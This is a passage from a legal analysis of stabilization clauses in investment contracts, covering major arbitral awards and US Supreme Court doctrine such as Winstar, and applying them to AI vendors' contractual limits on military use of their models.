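Investors therefore try to limit the host country's control over which law applies and who decides disputes. The contract may apply international law alongside national law, or apply national law only as it stood on a certain date. It usually sends disputes to international arbitration, where a panel outside the country's courts makes a binding decision. Bowman argues that the stabilization clause, the choice of law and the arbitration agreement depend on each other. Arbitrators who had to apply the host country's current law might have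 to accept the very change the company was disputing. A favorable choice of law would help less if the government's own courts interpreted it. The company may also need the state to waive its sovereign immunity, or the company could win an award and be unable to collect.

In some countries, parliament approves the contract as a statute. In Azerbaijan, an approved oil contract becomes a law and takes precedence over other laws, including future ones. Parliamentary approval helps answer the objection that a minister had no authority to promise an exemption from legislation, but it doesn't settle whether a later parliament could repeal the statute.

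In an umbrella clause of an investment treaty, the host state promises the investor's home state that it will honor its contracts with that state's investors. Breaking a stabilization clause might therefore also breach the treaty, though tribunals have disagreed about when investors can use umbrella clauses this way. Treaties also commonly promise fair and equitable treatment and restrict expropriation. A stabilization clause helps investors bring claims under these provisions because it is written evidence of what the state led them to expect. Cameron (2020), in *Stabilization Clauses*, asks whether contract clauses have become less necessary now that investors have more ways to protect themselves.

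### What the contracts contain

Most investment contracts are confidential, so people long argued about these clauses without knowing how common each type was. Shemberg's study was probably the first to compare them across many industries and regions. It was a joint project of the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, and John Ruggie, the UN special representative on business and human rights. The study covered 76 contracts from the 1990s and 2000s, plus 12 model contracts. Law firms supplied most of the 76, usually as extracts with the names removed.

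Shemberg sorted the clauses by method and by scope. A "full" clause covers every kind of law, while a "limited" one covers only some laws or, for an equilibrium clause, only losses above a threshold. The table separates contracts in countries belonging to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, from the rest. Turkey is listed with the non-OECD countries, although it is a member.

| Type of clause | OECD contracts | Other contracts |
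|---|---|---|
| Full freezing | 0 | 6 |
| Limited freezing | 0 | 6 |
| Full economic equilibrium | 2 | 25 |
| Limited economic equilibrium | 6 | 22 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 6 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

Under the OECD contracts, the company generally had to obey new laws and bear the cost of those that applied to everyone. These contracts mostly limited compensation to laws that discriminated against the investor, though some shared the cost of laws aimed at its industry. According to the British government's model contract, companies should bear or share the risk because they had proved good at managing changes in law. Outside the OECD, the principle was usually that the state should fully compensate the investor, whatever the reason for the new law.

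The sample can't show how common these clauses are worldwide, because it wasn't random and included only eight contracts from OECD countries. None of those eight was for a mine or an oilfield, while half of the mining, oil and gas contracts in the sample had freezing clauses. The absence of freezing clauses in the OECD group may partly reflect the industries in it. The difference in equilibrium clauses is more convincing, since it also appears among contracts for roads, railways and power plants.

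Shemberg especially wanted to know whether the clauses covered social and environmental laws, such as minimum wages and pollution limits. The study gives no total, but its figures for each category suggest that at least 50 of the 76 contracts covered some or all of these laws. The 33 full freezing and full equilibrium clauses covered all of them, as did at least one hybrid. Two of the limited freezing clauses covered some, as did most of the 22 limited equilibrium clauses outside the OECD, although the study is inconsistent about the exact number of these.

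Some clauses protected investors even from changes in law they could foresee. A Latin American power company renewed its contract in the 2000s but kept the original reference date for environmental law, so it could seek compensation for rules already in force at the time of renewal. The contract for a gas pipeline through Georgia protected investors from new labor laws that only matched European Union standards, until 2016 or until Georgia became a candidate for membership, whichever came later. BP and its partners gave up that protection after human rights groups criticized similar terms in another pipeline contract.

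### The move away from freezing

Most of the practitioners Shemberg interviewed considered freezing clauses outdated, yet 12 of the 76 contracts had one. By 2016 they seemed to be rarer in oil and gas. Mansour and Nakhle reviewed the laws and contracts of 19 developing countries and Mexico, and found freezing clauses in only three countries. For two of these, Côte d'Ivoire and Papua New Guinea, they had only old documents. The third, Ghana, had gone against the trend by replacing a broader clause with a freezing one. We can't calculate a rate of decline from the two surveys, because Shemberg counted contracts while Mansour and Nakhle counted countries. Mansour and Nakhle could also trace changes over time in only ten of the countries.

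There are good reasons for the shift. Many lawyers doubt that a state can validly promise not to apply its future laws, but a promise to pay for those laws' effects is easier to reconcile with its power to legislate. Freezing also creates a lot of work for tax offices, which may have to apply a different year's tax code to each project. Listing every tax in advance is hard too, so a government can get around a narrow freeze by introducing a charge under a new name.

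Equilibrium clauses can also work in the government's favor. Many older freezing clauses protected companies from tax increases but still let them benefit from tax cuts. Newer equilibrium clauses are more likely to adjust the contract in both directions. Mansour and Nakhle still doubt that equilibrium clauses achieve their aims any better than the older clauses did, particularly in countries with weak courts and tax offices.

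It is less clear whether the clauses have become narrower. CONNEX's *Stabilization Clauses in Mining* (2021), a commentary from a group that advises governments on such deals, describes modern clauses as usually limited to taxes and similar payments, and to a fixed number of years. Mansour and Nakhle found no general move in that direction, but they studied oil contracts, which may differ from mining contracts.

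### Why an AI restriction is a different problem

Investors use these clauses to protect themselves from burdens the state might place on them. Each type of clause would work differently for an AI vendor with a use restriction, because the vendor is trying to keep a limit on what the state itself does.

Suppose OpenAI's contract had a perfectly drafted equilibrium clause, and the Pentagon then stopped requiring human approval for certain attacks. OpenAI's costs wouldn't rise, and its revenue might increase because the Pentagon could use the model for more things. OpenAI's cash flow would be at least as high as under the old policy, so the formula would give zero compensation. The people most at risk from the looser policy would be those near the targets, who aren't parties to the contract.

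An equilibrium clause allows the law to change and sets who pays for the change. That can satisfy a mining company, because it stood to lose money, but a vendor that objects to autonomous attacks presumably doesn't want to be paid for allowing them. Investment contracts have therefore been moving away from the kind of promise that such a vendor needs. The parties could still agree on a fixed payment for each prohibited use, which would at least make a breach expensive.

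A freezing clause is closer to what OpenAI described, but it would be harder for an AI company to use than for a mining company. The frozen rules for a mine mostly govern the mining company, which can keep following them and will notice a higher tax bill. Because the frozen rules for a weapon govern the military, OpenAI can't follow them on the Pentagon's behalf, and if the work is classified, it may not find out that someone has broken them.

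In one respect, the AI vendor asks for less than a mining company that relies on a freezing clause. The mining company wants to be exempt from a rule that binds everyone else, whereas the Pentagon could keep a stricter promise to its vendor and still comply with a looser directive.

The intangibility clause may be the most useful template because it bars the government from changing the contract without the vendor's consent. That is the main protection a vendor needs if the contract itself contains the restriction, as Anthropic's apparently did. An AI company is less dependent on one government than a mining company is, because it can sell the same AI model to other customers. But the Pentagon can turn to other AI suppliers, while a government with one large mine may struggle to replace the company that runs it.

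OpenAI would also lack most of the legal supports for a stabilization clause. Investment treaties protect foreign investors, so OpenAI couldn't use one against its own government. A dispute over its contract would normally go to a US court or contract appeals board, which would apply US law, and Congress hasn't enacted the contract as a statute. IISD's *Stabilization in investment contracts* describes stabilization clauses as rarely used, and largely unconstitutional, in most developed countries.

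## How arbitral tribunals have treated stabilization clauses

An arbitral tribunal's ruling, called an award, binds only the parties, so later tribunals can disagree with it. They still often cite earlier awards, and a few oil and mining cases come up in almost every discussion of stabilization clauses.

### Three arbitrators and one Libyan clause

On 7 December 1971, Libya nationalized BP's oil concession in reprisal against Britain, which it blamed for Iran's occupation of three Persian Gulf islands in late November, as Britain withdrew from the region. On 1 September 1973, Libya took 51% of the interests of nine foreign oil companies. In February 1974 it took the remaining 49% from three of them: Texaco, its partner California Asiatic, and the Libyan American Oil Company (LIAMCO).

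The concessions in all three cases had a freezing clause like the one in Libya's 1955 model. Libya refused to take part in the arbitrations, so the president of the International Court of Justice appointed a sole arbitrator for each. All three arbitrators held that Libya owed the companies a remedy for ending the concessions early, but they disagreed about whether a company could get its concession back.

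Gunnar Lagergren, a Swedish judge, decided BP's case against Libya in 1973. He found that Libya had taken BP's concession for political reasons unrelated to the concession, and that the taking was arbitrary and discriminatory. BP asked him to declare that the concession still existed. He refused, even though he considered the taking unlawful. He concluded from earlier cases that when a state has clearly ended a concession for good, the company can claim only damages.

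René-Jean Dupuy, a French law professor, took the opposite view in the Texaco case in January 1977. He reasoned that a state uses its sovereignty when it makes a contract, so promising to leave the contract unchanged for a fixed period doesn't surrender that sovereignty. Libya could still nationalize other companies, but it couldn't use nationalization to cancel its promise to the two companies in the case. Dupuy also held that the normal remedy for a broken obligation is to restore what the injured party lost, unless that is impossible. He ordered Libya to perform the concessions and gave it about five months to comply.

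LIAMCO also wanted its concessions restored and, according to the case summary *LIAMCO v Libya*, asked for damages only as an alternative. Sobhi Mahmassani, a Lebanese jurist, decided in April 1977 that the contract was binding but that Libya had a sovereign right to nationalize if it paid compensation. He thought forcing a state to return a concession would be an intolerable interference in its internal affairs.

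| Case | What the arbitrator decided | What the company received |
|---|---|---|
| BP (1973) | Damages, with the amount left for later | A settlement in 1974, with about £17 million in cash after the two sides offset their claims |
| Texaco and California Asiatic (1977) | Libya must perform the concessions | A settlement in 1977 for $152 million worth of crude oil |
| LIAMCO (1977) | About $80 million, including $66 million for the lost concession rights | A settlement, after LIAMCO had tried to enforce the award in several countries' courts; the amount is unclear |

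Dupuy could not force Libya to let the companies back in, and they accepted oil instead. His order may have improved their bargaining position, but we can't tell by how much, because the three companies' losses differed in size.

### The argument from permanent sovereignty

Governments also had a more general objection to stabilization clauses. In 1962, the UN General Assembly declared that peoples and nations have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. Governments argued that because this sovereignty is permanent, one government can't sign part of it away for decades, and its successors can ignore any clause that would do so. The objection had force in the 1970s because many oil-producing states had become independent fairly recently, and some had concessions dating from when a foreign power ran much of their external affairs.

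Dupuy answered that the 1962 resolution also called for states to observe in good faith the investment agreements they had freely made. A December 1973 resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by 108 votes to 1 with 16 abstentions, was much more favorable to Libya. But the paragraph that let each state decide on compensation under its own law received only 86 votes, with 11 against and 28 abstentions. Dupuy gave the 1962 text more weight as evidence of international law because both rich and poor countries had supported it, whereas many industrial countries had opposed the later texts or abstained.

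His approach can be criticized for giving the investors' home countries something close to a veto over new rules. Still, later tribunals mostly agreed with him that a state can bind itself. The tribunal in the Aminoil case, discussed below, found no basis for the claim that permanent sovereignty forbids states to give investors such guarantees. Permanent sovereignty has had more influence on how tribunals interpret the clauses, since a tribunal that takes it seriously will want clear evidence that the state meant to give up a power.

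### A promise about a company's legal form

Most stabilization disputes are about taxes or the loss of a whole concession. ICSID's *Agip Spa v. The Government of The People's Republic of the Congo* (1979) is closer to a dispute over a non-financial condition. (ICSID, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, is the World Bank body that administers many arbitrations between investors and states.)

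In January 1974, the Republic of the Congo nationalized the companies that distributed oil products, except the local subsidiary of AGIP, an Italian company. AGIP sold half the subsidiary's shares to the government. In return, the government promised that the subsidiary would remain a private-law company, and that later changes to company law affecting its structure wouldn't apply to it. Despite these promises, the government nationalized the subsidiary in April 1975.

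The tribunal held that the nationalization was incompatible with these promises. The Congo kept its full power to legislate for everyone else, but it couldn't rely on the new law against a company it had promised to exempt. This resembles Dupuy's reasoning in the Texaco case, perhaps because he was one of the three arbitrators, as ICCA's *AGIP SpA v People's Republic of the Congo* records. (ICCA is an international association for arbitration.)

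The promise concerned what kind of company the subsidiary would be, but AGIP claimed compensation, and the tribunal awarded it. It isn't clear from the public record how much the Congo eventually paid.

### Whether a ban on nationalization must be explicit

In 1948, the ruler of Kuwait granted the American Independent Oil Company (Aminoil) a 60-year concession. Article 17 said he would not annul the agreement by legislation, administrative measures or "by any other act whatever," except in a few listed cases such as the company's default. The parties revised the agreement in 1961, the year Kuwait became fully independent, and kept this protection. In September 1977, Kuwait ended the concession by decree and took over the company's assets.

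In Reuter, Sultan and Fitzmaurice's *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982), two of the three arbitrators, Paul Reuter and Hamed Sultan, held that the stabilization clause, Article 17, did not prevent Kuwait from nationalizing the company. They accepted that a state can promise by contract not to nationalize a company. But they considered this such a serious commitment that the contract would have to state it expressly, and they expected it to cover only a fairly short period. Article 17 didn't mention nationalization, and it applied for 60 years. They weren't willing to infer from general words that Kuwait had given up such an important power for so long.

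The majority also relied on the fact that Kuwait had gradually taken more of the revenue and more control over the industry since 1948, and that Aminoil had gone along with many of these changes. In their view, the relationship between the parties had changed so that the clause no longer had the absolute force its wording suggested. The clause still ruled out a confiscatory taking and strengthened Aminoil's claim to proper compensation.

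Gerald Fitzmaurice, a former judge of the International Court of Justice, agreed with the outcome but rejected this reasoning. In his view, nationalizing the company plainly ended the agreement, which the ruler had promised not to do by any act whatever. It made no difference that the clause didn't use the word "nationalization." Fitzmaurice also argued that a taking can be confiscatory even if the state pays generous compensation, because a company that bargained for the right to keep operating has still lost that right.

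Fitzmaurice has the better argument on the text, since it is hard to think of broader words than "any other act whatever." The majority's approach makes more sense as a rule of caution. A ruler who signs a 60-year contract binds future governments, so it seems reasonable to require unusually clear language before assuming he gave up a major public power on their behalf. Drafters can satisfy that rule by naming the power and setting a time limit.

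Both sides had agreed beforehand that restoring the concession was impracticable, so neither asked the tribunal to do it. The arbitrators valued what Kuwait had taken at about $206 million and subtracted about $123 million that Aminoil owed. Interest and an allowance for inflation raised the remaining $83 million to almost $180 million, which Kuwait paid.

### Taxes and the meaning of old rules

From the 1990s, investors could increasingly bring claims under investment treaties, and disputes shifted from the seizure of whole businesses towards taxes and regulation. In *Duke Energy v. Peru* (2008), the state had reinterpreted its law without amending it. Peru had signed a legal stability agreement, a contract that guaranteed the tax regime in force when Duke Energy invested in a Peruvian power company. The tax authority later reassessed the company's taxes, partly because it took a new view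 of a 1996 merger.

Peru said it was simply applying the old law. The tribunal held that tax stability covered more than the wording of the law, and identified three separate guarantees:

- Peru could not amend the stabilized laws to the investor's detriment.
- Peru could not abandon a stable interpretation that existed when the parties signed the agreement.
- Even if there was no stable interpretation, Peru could not apply the stabilized laws in a patently unreasonable or arbitrary way.

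The tribunal awarded Duke Energy about $18.4 million, and Peru failed to get the award annulled.

*Duke Energy* bears on Tillipman's worry about who interprets the rules in OpenAI's contract. If a court followed it, a static reference could protect a rule's interpretation as well as its text. The vendor would still have to show that the interpretation was settled at signing, which would be hard for a phrase as loose as "appropriate levels of human judgment."

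Two cases against Ecuador were about an economic equilibrium clause. Under this clause, if a tax change affected the contract's economics, a correction factor would adjust the shares of oil that went to the company and the state. In 2006, when oil prices were rising, Ecuador passed Law 42, a windfall profits levy that took 50% of any revenue above the oil price at the time the company signed its contract. Ecuador raised the rate to 99% in October 2007. If the price at signing was $25 a barrel and oil sold for $65, a company would have paid $20 a barrel at the lower rate and $39.60 at the higher one. Ecuador did not apply the correction factor.

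In *Burlington v. Ecuador*, the tribunal accepted in 2012 that the levy triggered the clause and that the correction was mandatory. But Burlington, the American parent company, had brought the claim, while its subsidiary had signed the contracts. A majority held that Burlington couldn't use the treaty's umbrella clause to enforce a contract to which it wasn't a party. Burlington won compensation for Ecuador's later seizure of the oil fields. In 2017, the tribunal awarded Burlington about $380 million and awarded Ecuador about $42 million on its counterclaims, most of it for environmental damage. The two sides then settled for $337 million.

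The two companies worked in the same oil fields under the same contracts, but only Perenco, a French company, could enforce the tax clause directly, because it had signed the contracts itself. In 2014 its tribunal held that the 99% rate breached both the contracts and the investment treaty, although the 50% rate had not breached the treaty. It also held that Ecuador had later expropriated the investment by terminating the contracts. Perenco won about $449 million in 2019, which an annulment committee cut to about $412 million in 2021. Ecuador agreed to pay in installments.

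### Which project the promise covers

Freeport-McMoRan, an American mining company, lost the largest recent case of this kind because of the scope of its agreement. Its Peruvian subsidiary, Cerro Verde, signed a 15-year stability agreement in 1998. The agreement described a $237 million investment in "the leaching project of Cerro Verde," which would raise copper output from 72 million to 105 million pounds a year. Leaching dissolves copper out of heaps of ore. From 2004 the company invested another $850 million at the same mine in a concentrator, a plant that uses a different process on a different ore.

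*Freeport-McMoran Inc. v. Republic of Peru* (ICSID, 2024) concerned a mining royalty that Peru introduced in 2004 and charged on ore processed in the concentrator at the Cerro Verde mine. Freeport argued that Peruvian mining law stabilized the whole mining concession, including anything the company built there later. Two of the three arbitrators disagreed. They read the law as protecting only the project described in the feasibility study the company had submitted, and the stabilization agreement never mentioned a concentrator. Cerro Verde's own former president testified that the reference to leaching alone had been "the elephant in the room" for the parent company.

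Freeport also relied on oral assurances. The ministry's director of mining testified that she had told the company the agreement would cover the concentrator, and that when the company asked whether it should request this in writing, she had answered, "I think not." A company witness said that a 2004 email recorded one of the assurances but that all the company's emails from that period had been erased. The majority found it hard to believe that a company would keep no record of an assurance affecting an investment of more than $800 million. In any case, they held, the director had no authority to extend the agreement, and more senior officials had contradicted her. The company had asked for a written addendum in 2004, citing a "need for certainty," but never received one.

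Guido Tawil, the dissenting arbitrator, regarded "leaching project" as only a label. In his view, the law determined the scope of the stability guarantee, which covered the entire mining unit. He noted that other Peruvian stability agreements also had titles that didn't describe their scope, and he found it implausible that the company had voluntarily accepted less than the law offered. Even if the law was ambiguous, he thought it would be unfair for Peru to charge penalties and interest to a company that had relied on a reasonable reading of it.

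Freeport had claimed at least $942.4 million and received nothing. The tribunal left each side to pay its own costs, which were about $32 million for Freeport and about $7 million for Peru. The majority also rejected Freeport's complaint about taxes on the leaching operation, which the agreement did cover. Because Cerro Verde hadn't kept separate accounts for its two operations, the majority found nothing improper in how the tax authority had assessed those taxes.

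The dispute isn't over. Freeport asked for a partial annulment in September 2024, but the annulment committee suspended that proceeding on 10 April 2026 because Peru had asked for an official interpretation of the award, according to ICSID's *Decision on the Respondent's Request for the Suspension of the Proceeding* (2026). Mealey's *ICSID Committee Pauses Review Of Award Denying Peruvian Mining Claims* (2026) reported in May that the committee had refused to reconsider. Freeport was still contesting Peru's request in July, when it filed its *Rejoinder on the Application for Interpretation* (2026). A company with a 21% stake in the mine has also brought a claim over the royalties, and UNCTAD's *SMM Cerro v. Peru* listed that claim as pending in 2024.

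Tullow Oil did much better in a recent case with a freezing clause. Ghana's tax authority had demanded $320 million from the company under a tax on profits that a local branch sends to its foreign parent. Tullow began arbitration in 2021, relying on petroleum agreements from 2004 and 2006. In January 2025 it announced in *Successful outcome of Ghana tax arbitration* that the tribunal had found that the tax fell outside the regime in those agreements. Tullow doesn't have to pay the $320 million or any future assessment of the same tax on these operations.

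Stephens (2026), in *Shifting the goal post, recalibrating the metre*, describes the Tullow tribunal's approach as strict and literal, with a strong preference for enforcing freezing clauses. The majority in Freeport's case also began with the literal text. Because a literal reading excludes anything the contract doesn't list, it protects an investor from new taxes if the contract lists the taxes it must pay, but leaves new projects unprotected if it lists the projects covered.

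### What happens without a clause

In *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007), the investor had no stabilization clause. A Norwegian company's subsidiary had agreed with the city of Vilnius to build car parks and run the city's parking system. Changes in national law then undermined the plan, partly by limiting the fees the city could let the company collect, and the city ended the contract in 2004.

The tribunal rejected all the company's claims. It held that states have the right to change their laws unless they have agreed otherwise in a stabilization clause or something similar. Lithuania was moving from Soviet rule towards membership of the European Union, so any investor should have expected its laws to change. The tribunal added that the company could have asked for such a clause and, with hindsight, should have.

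The tribunal in *Paushok v. Mongolia* (2011) reached a similar conclusion about a 68% windfall tax on gold. It noted that Mongolian law allowed investors to seek stability agreements and that the Russian investor had not obtained one. Neither case makes a stabilization clause strictly necessary, since tribunals sometimes protect investors who relied on other specific assurances or whom the state treated arbitrarily. But an investor who could have negotiated for protection and didn't will find it harder to claim that it could expect the law to stay the same.

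### How far the clauses worked

Ten of the cases above involved a stabilization clause, and no tribunal in those cases decided that the state had lacked the power to make the promise. In seven (the three Libyan cases, AGIP, Duke Energy, Perenco and Tullow), the company won at least partly because the state had broken a contract containing such a clause or had tried to collect a tax that the clause excluded. Aminoil's clause didn't prevent the nationalization but supported the claim for compensation. Burlington's clause applied to the levy, but the company couldn't enforce the clause. Freeport's clause didn't cover the plant in dispute.

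Tribunals usually gave the clauses some effect, and the companies that had trouble with them mostly did so because of what the clauses covered. The contract hadn't named the power that the state used, or the new plant, or the company that later sued. These problems were visible in the text from the start. Tribunals did not always read the clauses narrowly, however. The *Duke Energy* tribunal extended a promise about tax law to cover the way officials interpreted it.

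Arbitrators held that the state owed money in seven of the ten cases, although Burlington's compensation was for the seizure of the oil fields, not the breach of the tax clause. Only Dupuy ordered a state to resume performing a contract, and Libya never did. Money was the more common remedy partly because of what the companies wanted. AGIP asked for compensation, and Aminoil had agreed in advance that it couldn't resume operations.

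Tullow is the one company that kept its old rules. It probably helped that Ghana was trying to collect money, because Tullow could benefit from the ruling by not paying. Texaco, by contrast, needed Libya to hand back oil fields that Libya already controlled.

### What the published awards leave out

These are the famous cases, and they may not be representative of stabilization disputes, many of which never produce an award. Suppose companies invoke their clauses against new taxes in 100 disputes. In 70 of them, the government sees that it would lose and withdraws the tax. The other 30 go to arbitration because the clauses are ambiguous. If companies win 15 of those, their success rate in the awards will be 50%, although the clauses worked in 85 of the 100 disputes. Awards can also make the clauses look more effective than they are, because a company with a hopeless clause may never bring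 a claim, and one that still has to work with the government may accept a bad settlement.

Confidentiality makes this worse. Cameron notes that the public record has improved because ICSID publishes many awards and others come to light when companies try to enforce them in national courts. Enforcement mainly reveals disputes in which the state didn't pay voluntarily. Commercial arbitrations like Tullow's are often confidential, and the public knows about that award mostly because Tullow is a listed company and had a favorable result to report to its shareholders. BNN Bloomberg's *Tullow Gains on $320 Million Ghana Tax Arbitration Case Win* (2025) reported that Ghana had also sent back-tax demands to MTN, Gold Fields and Kosmos Energy. If any of those companies relied on stability terms and settled privately, the settlement wouldn't appear among the awards.

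It is also hard to find out what states eventually paid, because after an award the parties may negotiate a discount, as Burlington did, or set off other debts, as BP did. A count of awards is therefore better evidence of how arbitrators read the clauses than of how much the clauses protected investors.

### What carries over to a use restriction

A vendor can take some encouragement from the awards, because arbitrators have repeatedly accepted that a government can make a binding promise about how it will use its public powers, even over something as important as its oil. But the awards don't bind US courts, which have their own rules on such promises.

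OpenAI's published weapons clause lacks the explicit wording that the Aminoil majority required. Control of the armed forces is at least as central to sovereignty as control of oil fields, so a tribunal that required such wording to bind Kuwait would presumably require it to bind the Pentagon too. A ban that expressly survived changes in policy, for a term of perhaps three years, would fit the majority's test much better.

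Freeport's experience also suggests that a contract should state whether a restriction covers later models and projects. Otherwise, a restriction written for one deployment, such as a model for classified networks, may not cover a new system that the Pentagon buys two years later under a separate order. And if a company can't rely on oral assurances from a government's own director of mining, a vendor should be very reluctant to rely on its own public statements about what a clause was meant to achieve. The vendor should get the government's understanding in writing from someone with authority to bind the government.

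The remedies in these cases are less encouraging. The awards compensated companies for financial losses, but a vendor may not lose money when the military breaks a use restriction. The vendor would want an order to stop the violation, which investment law is badly suited to provide. The ICSID Convention requires every member state to enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a judgment of its own courts, but it doesn't require them to enforce orders to do or stop doing something. Under the US–Peru trade agreement, which governed Freeport's treaty claims, a tribunal can order the state to return property, but the state may choose to pay damages instead.

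Fitzmaurice's objection applies even more strongly to AI use restrictions. Aminoil had lost a business, which has a market value that arbitrators can at least try to estimate. They have no comparable way to price a vendor's interest in having a person approve each attack.

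## Whether a government can bind itself against its own later law

In US law, a contract can't stop Congress or the president from changing the rules, but the government may have to pay if the new rules lead it to break a promise. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), about promises that regulators made to savings and loan associations, which take deposits and lend mostly for homes.

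When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, many thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. Some 435 failed between 1981 and 1983. The federal agency that insured their deposits was running out of money, so regulators encouraged healthier firms to take over the failing ones. In 1981, a thrift called Glendale, with a net worth of $277 million, took over a Florida thrift whose liabilities exceeded its assets by more than $734 million. Regulators agreed to let Glendale record the shortfall as an asset called supervisory goodwill, count it toward its required capital, and write it off over 40 years. Without that agreement, Glendale would have been insolvent by about $460 million as soon as the deal closed.

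In 1989, Congress barred thrifts from counting this goodwill as capital. Three thrifts sued the government for breach of contract and won by seven votes to two. Regulators seized and liquidated two of them, while the third, Glendale, survived by raising private money. The government raised several defenses that private companies don't have, and it would probably raise them against an AI vendor too.

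### Authority to make the promise

An official can bind the US government only within the authority the law gives them. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers insured replanted wheat after the government's local agents told them the policy would cover it. The Supreme Court held that the farmers couldn't recover their losses because a published regulation excluded replanted wheat, even though they hadn't known about the regulation.

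In *Winstar*, the government argued that regulators had no authority to bargain away Congress's power to change the law. Justice David Souter, who wrote the main opinion, answered that the regulators had only promised to cover the thrifts' losses if the law changed, which left Congress free to change it. A 1978 statute authorized this kind of promise by letting the deposit insurer guarantee a thrift against loss when that thrift took over a failing one.

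An AI vendor usually deals with a contracting officer, an official with written authority to sign contracts up to a certain value. That authority should normally cover a license that limits how the Pentagon uses a product. The officer's authority to promise that the Pentagon will keep Directive 3000.09 unchanged is more doubtful, because the deputy secretary controls the directive. A promise to pay whatever losses a later policy causes would also be risky, because the Antideficiency Act generally forbids officials to commit money that Congress hasn't provided. A fixed or capped payment would be safer.

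### When a promise must be unmistakable

Under the unmistakability doctrine, courts won't find that a government has given up a sovereign power unless the contract says so in unmistakable terms. The doctrine developed in cases where a company claimed protection that its contract didn't mention. In *Merrion v. Jicarilla Apache Tribe* (1982), for example, a tribe had leased land to oil companies in return for royalties and later taxed the oil and gas they extracted. The companies argued that the leases ruled out the tax. The Supreme Court refused to infer that the tribe had given up its power to tax from leases that didn't mention taxes.

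*Bowen v. Public Agencies Opposed to Social Security Entrapment* (1986), or *Bowen v. POSSE*, involved a right that the government had actually granted. California had enrolled public employees in Social Security under an agreement that let it withdraw them later, but Congress abolished that right in 1983. California and several public agencies asked the courts to block the new law or award compensation. They lost, partly because the Social Security Act expressly reserved Congress's right to amend it. The Court added that a government's contracts remain subject to its later legislation unless they unmistakably provide otherwise. The claims for compensation failed too, because the only sensible compensation would have been a refund of the plaintiffs' Social Security payments, which would have exempted them from the law.

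In *Winstar*, the justices disagreed about whether this doctrine applied to the thrifts at all.

| Justices | Did the promise have to be unmistakable? | Was the government liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Souter, Stevens, O'Connor and Breyer | No, because the thrifts wanted compensation for a loss, not an exemption from the new law | Yes |
| Scalia, Kennedy and Thomas | Yes, and it was | Yes |
| Rehnquist and Ginsburg | Yes, and it was not | No |

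Souter compared the regulators' promise to an example from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. Someone who promises that it will rain tomorrow can't control the weather, but can agree to pay if it stays dry. The regulators couldn't control Congress, but they could agree to bear the cost if it changed the law. Souter thought the doctrine should apply when enforcing a contract would block a sovereign power, for example by requiring a tax refund, but not to an ordinary contract to buy food for the army. For the many contracts in between, he asked whether a court could make the government pay for the risk it had accepted without stopping it from using its power.

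Justice Stephen Breyer joined Souter's opinion but wrote separately to stress that courts should usually read government contracts like private ones. He imagined the Pentagon selling surplus oil when both sides knew that a pending environmental law might prevent shipment. In his view, if a private seller would have to pay damages in that situation, the Pentagon should too.

Justice Antonin Scalia thought Souter's distinction was new and didn't work, since nearly every contractual promise amounts to an agreement to pay damages for not performing. He applied the unmistakability doctrine and found that the thrifts had satisfied it, because the bargain was about how the government would regulate them for decades. He reasoned that if the government could stop whenever it liked, it had promised nothing, so he didn't require a second promise to keep the first.

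Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected in dissent that lawyers could now avoid the doctrine by asking for damages. A company that wanted to escape a tax, for example, could claim that the government had implicitly agreed to compensate it for any increase. He also thought the thrifts' contracts could reasonably mean that the favorable treatment would last only until the law changed.

Five of the nine justices therefore thought the doctrine applied even to a claim for money, so an AI vendor would be unwise to rely on Souter's narrower view. Its contract should state expressly that the restriction continues after a change in law or policy. Scalia's opinion suggests that a court shouldn't demand much more than that. A vendor that wants a court to stop the military from using its product needs clear wording even more, because all nine justices accepted that the doctrine applies when a contract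 would block the use of a sovereign power.

The government also argued in *Winstar* that some powers are so basic that it can't contract them away, however clear the wording. In *Stone v. Mississippi* (1880), the Supreme Court held that a company's state charter to run a lottery couldn't prevent Mississippi from banning lotteries. Command of the armed forces is another obvious candidate. But Souter and Scalia both thought this rule didn't block the thrifts' claims, because the thrifts wanted damages and weren't trying to stop the government from regulating.

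### Public and general acts

The sovereign acts doctrine protects the government when one of its general measures happens to disrupt one of its own contracts. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a buyer bought silk from the Army's Ordnance Department, which promised to ship it within a certain time. The Railroad Administration, another federal body, then embargoed silk shipments by freight. By the time the silk arrived, its price had fallen and the buyer couldn't resell it at a profit. The Supreme Court refused to award damages because the embargo was a "public and general" act.

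As Souter explained in *Winstar*, a private seller held up by the same embargo could have argued that shipping on time was impossible. Normally a party can't use that excuse if it caused the obstacle. The sovereign acts doctrine makes an exception for the government, so that it isn't worse off than a private seller just because it also makes the laws.

The Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears most disputes over federal contracts, applied the doctrine to a military decision in *Conner Bros. Construction Co. v. Geren* (2008). A builder was working in an Army Ranger compound at Fort Benning, Georgia, when the war in Afghanistan began in 2001. The Army closed the site for about six weeks while the Rangers prepared for operations. It gave the builder more time to finish but refused to pay for the delay. The court agreed with the Army because the closure also kept out other contractors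 and was meant to protect military security, not to escape the contract.

It is harder to say when an act that affects the government's own contracts stops being general. Souter thought the defense should fail if the act had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own obligations. In debates on the 1989 law, several members of Congress complained that it broke the government's agreements with the thrifts, and one supporter replied that those contracts were not "written in stone." Souter considered this good evidence of the law's effect, but only two other justices joined this part of his opinion. Rehnquist argued that a 372-page statute reforming a whole industry was plainly general, and that courts shouldn't search through speeches in Congress for a selfish motive.

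Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with Souter's other reason for rejecting the defense, though she didn't join his discussion of general acts. Even if an act is general, the government must still meet the requirements of the ordinary impossibility defense. That defense requires an event that both sides assumed wouldn't happen, and a contract that doesn't place the risk on the government. The capital rules for thrifts had changed three times in 1982 alone. At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that the 1989 change was the kind of event the parties had thought might happen.

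### What the government has to pay for

If these defenses fail, the government is liable for breaking its promise, not for passing the law. The thrifts had to obey the 1989 law and didn't ask for an exemption. The government broke its promise when regulators applied the new limits and stopped counting the goodwill. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial court to decide how much the government owed.

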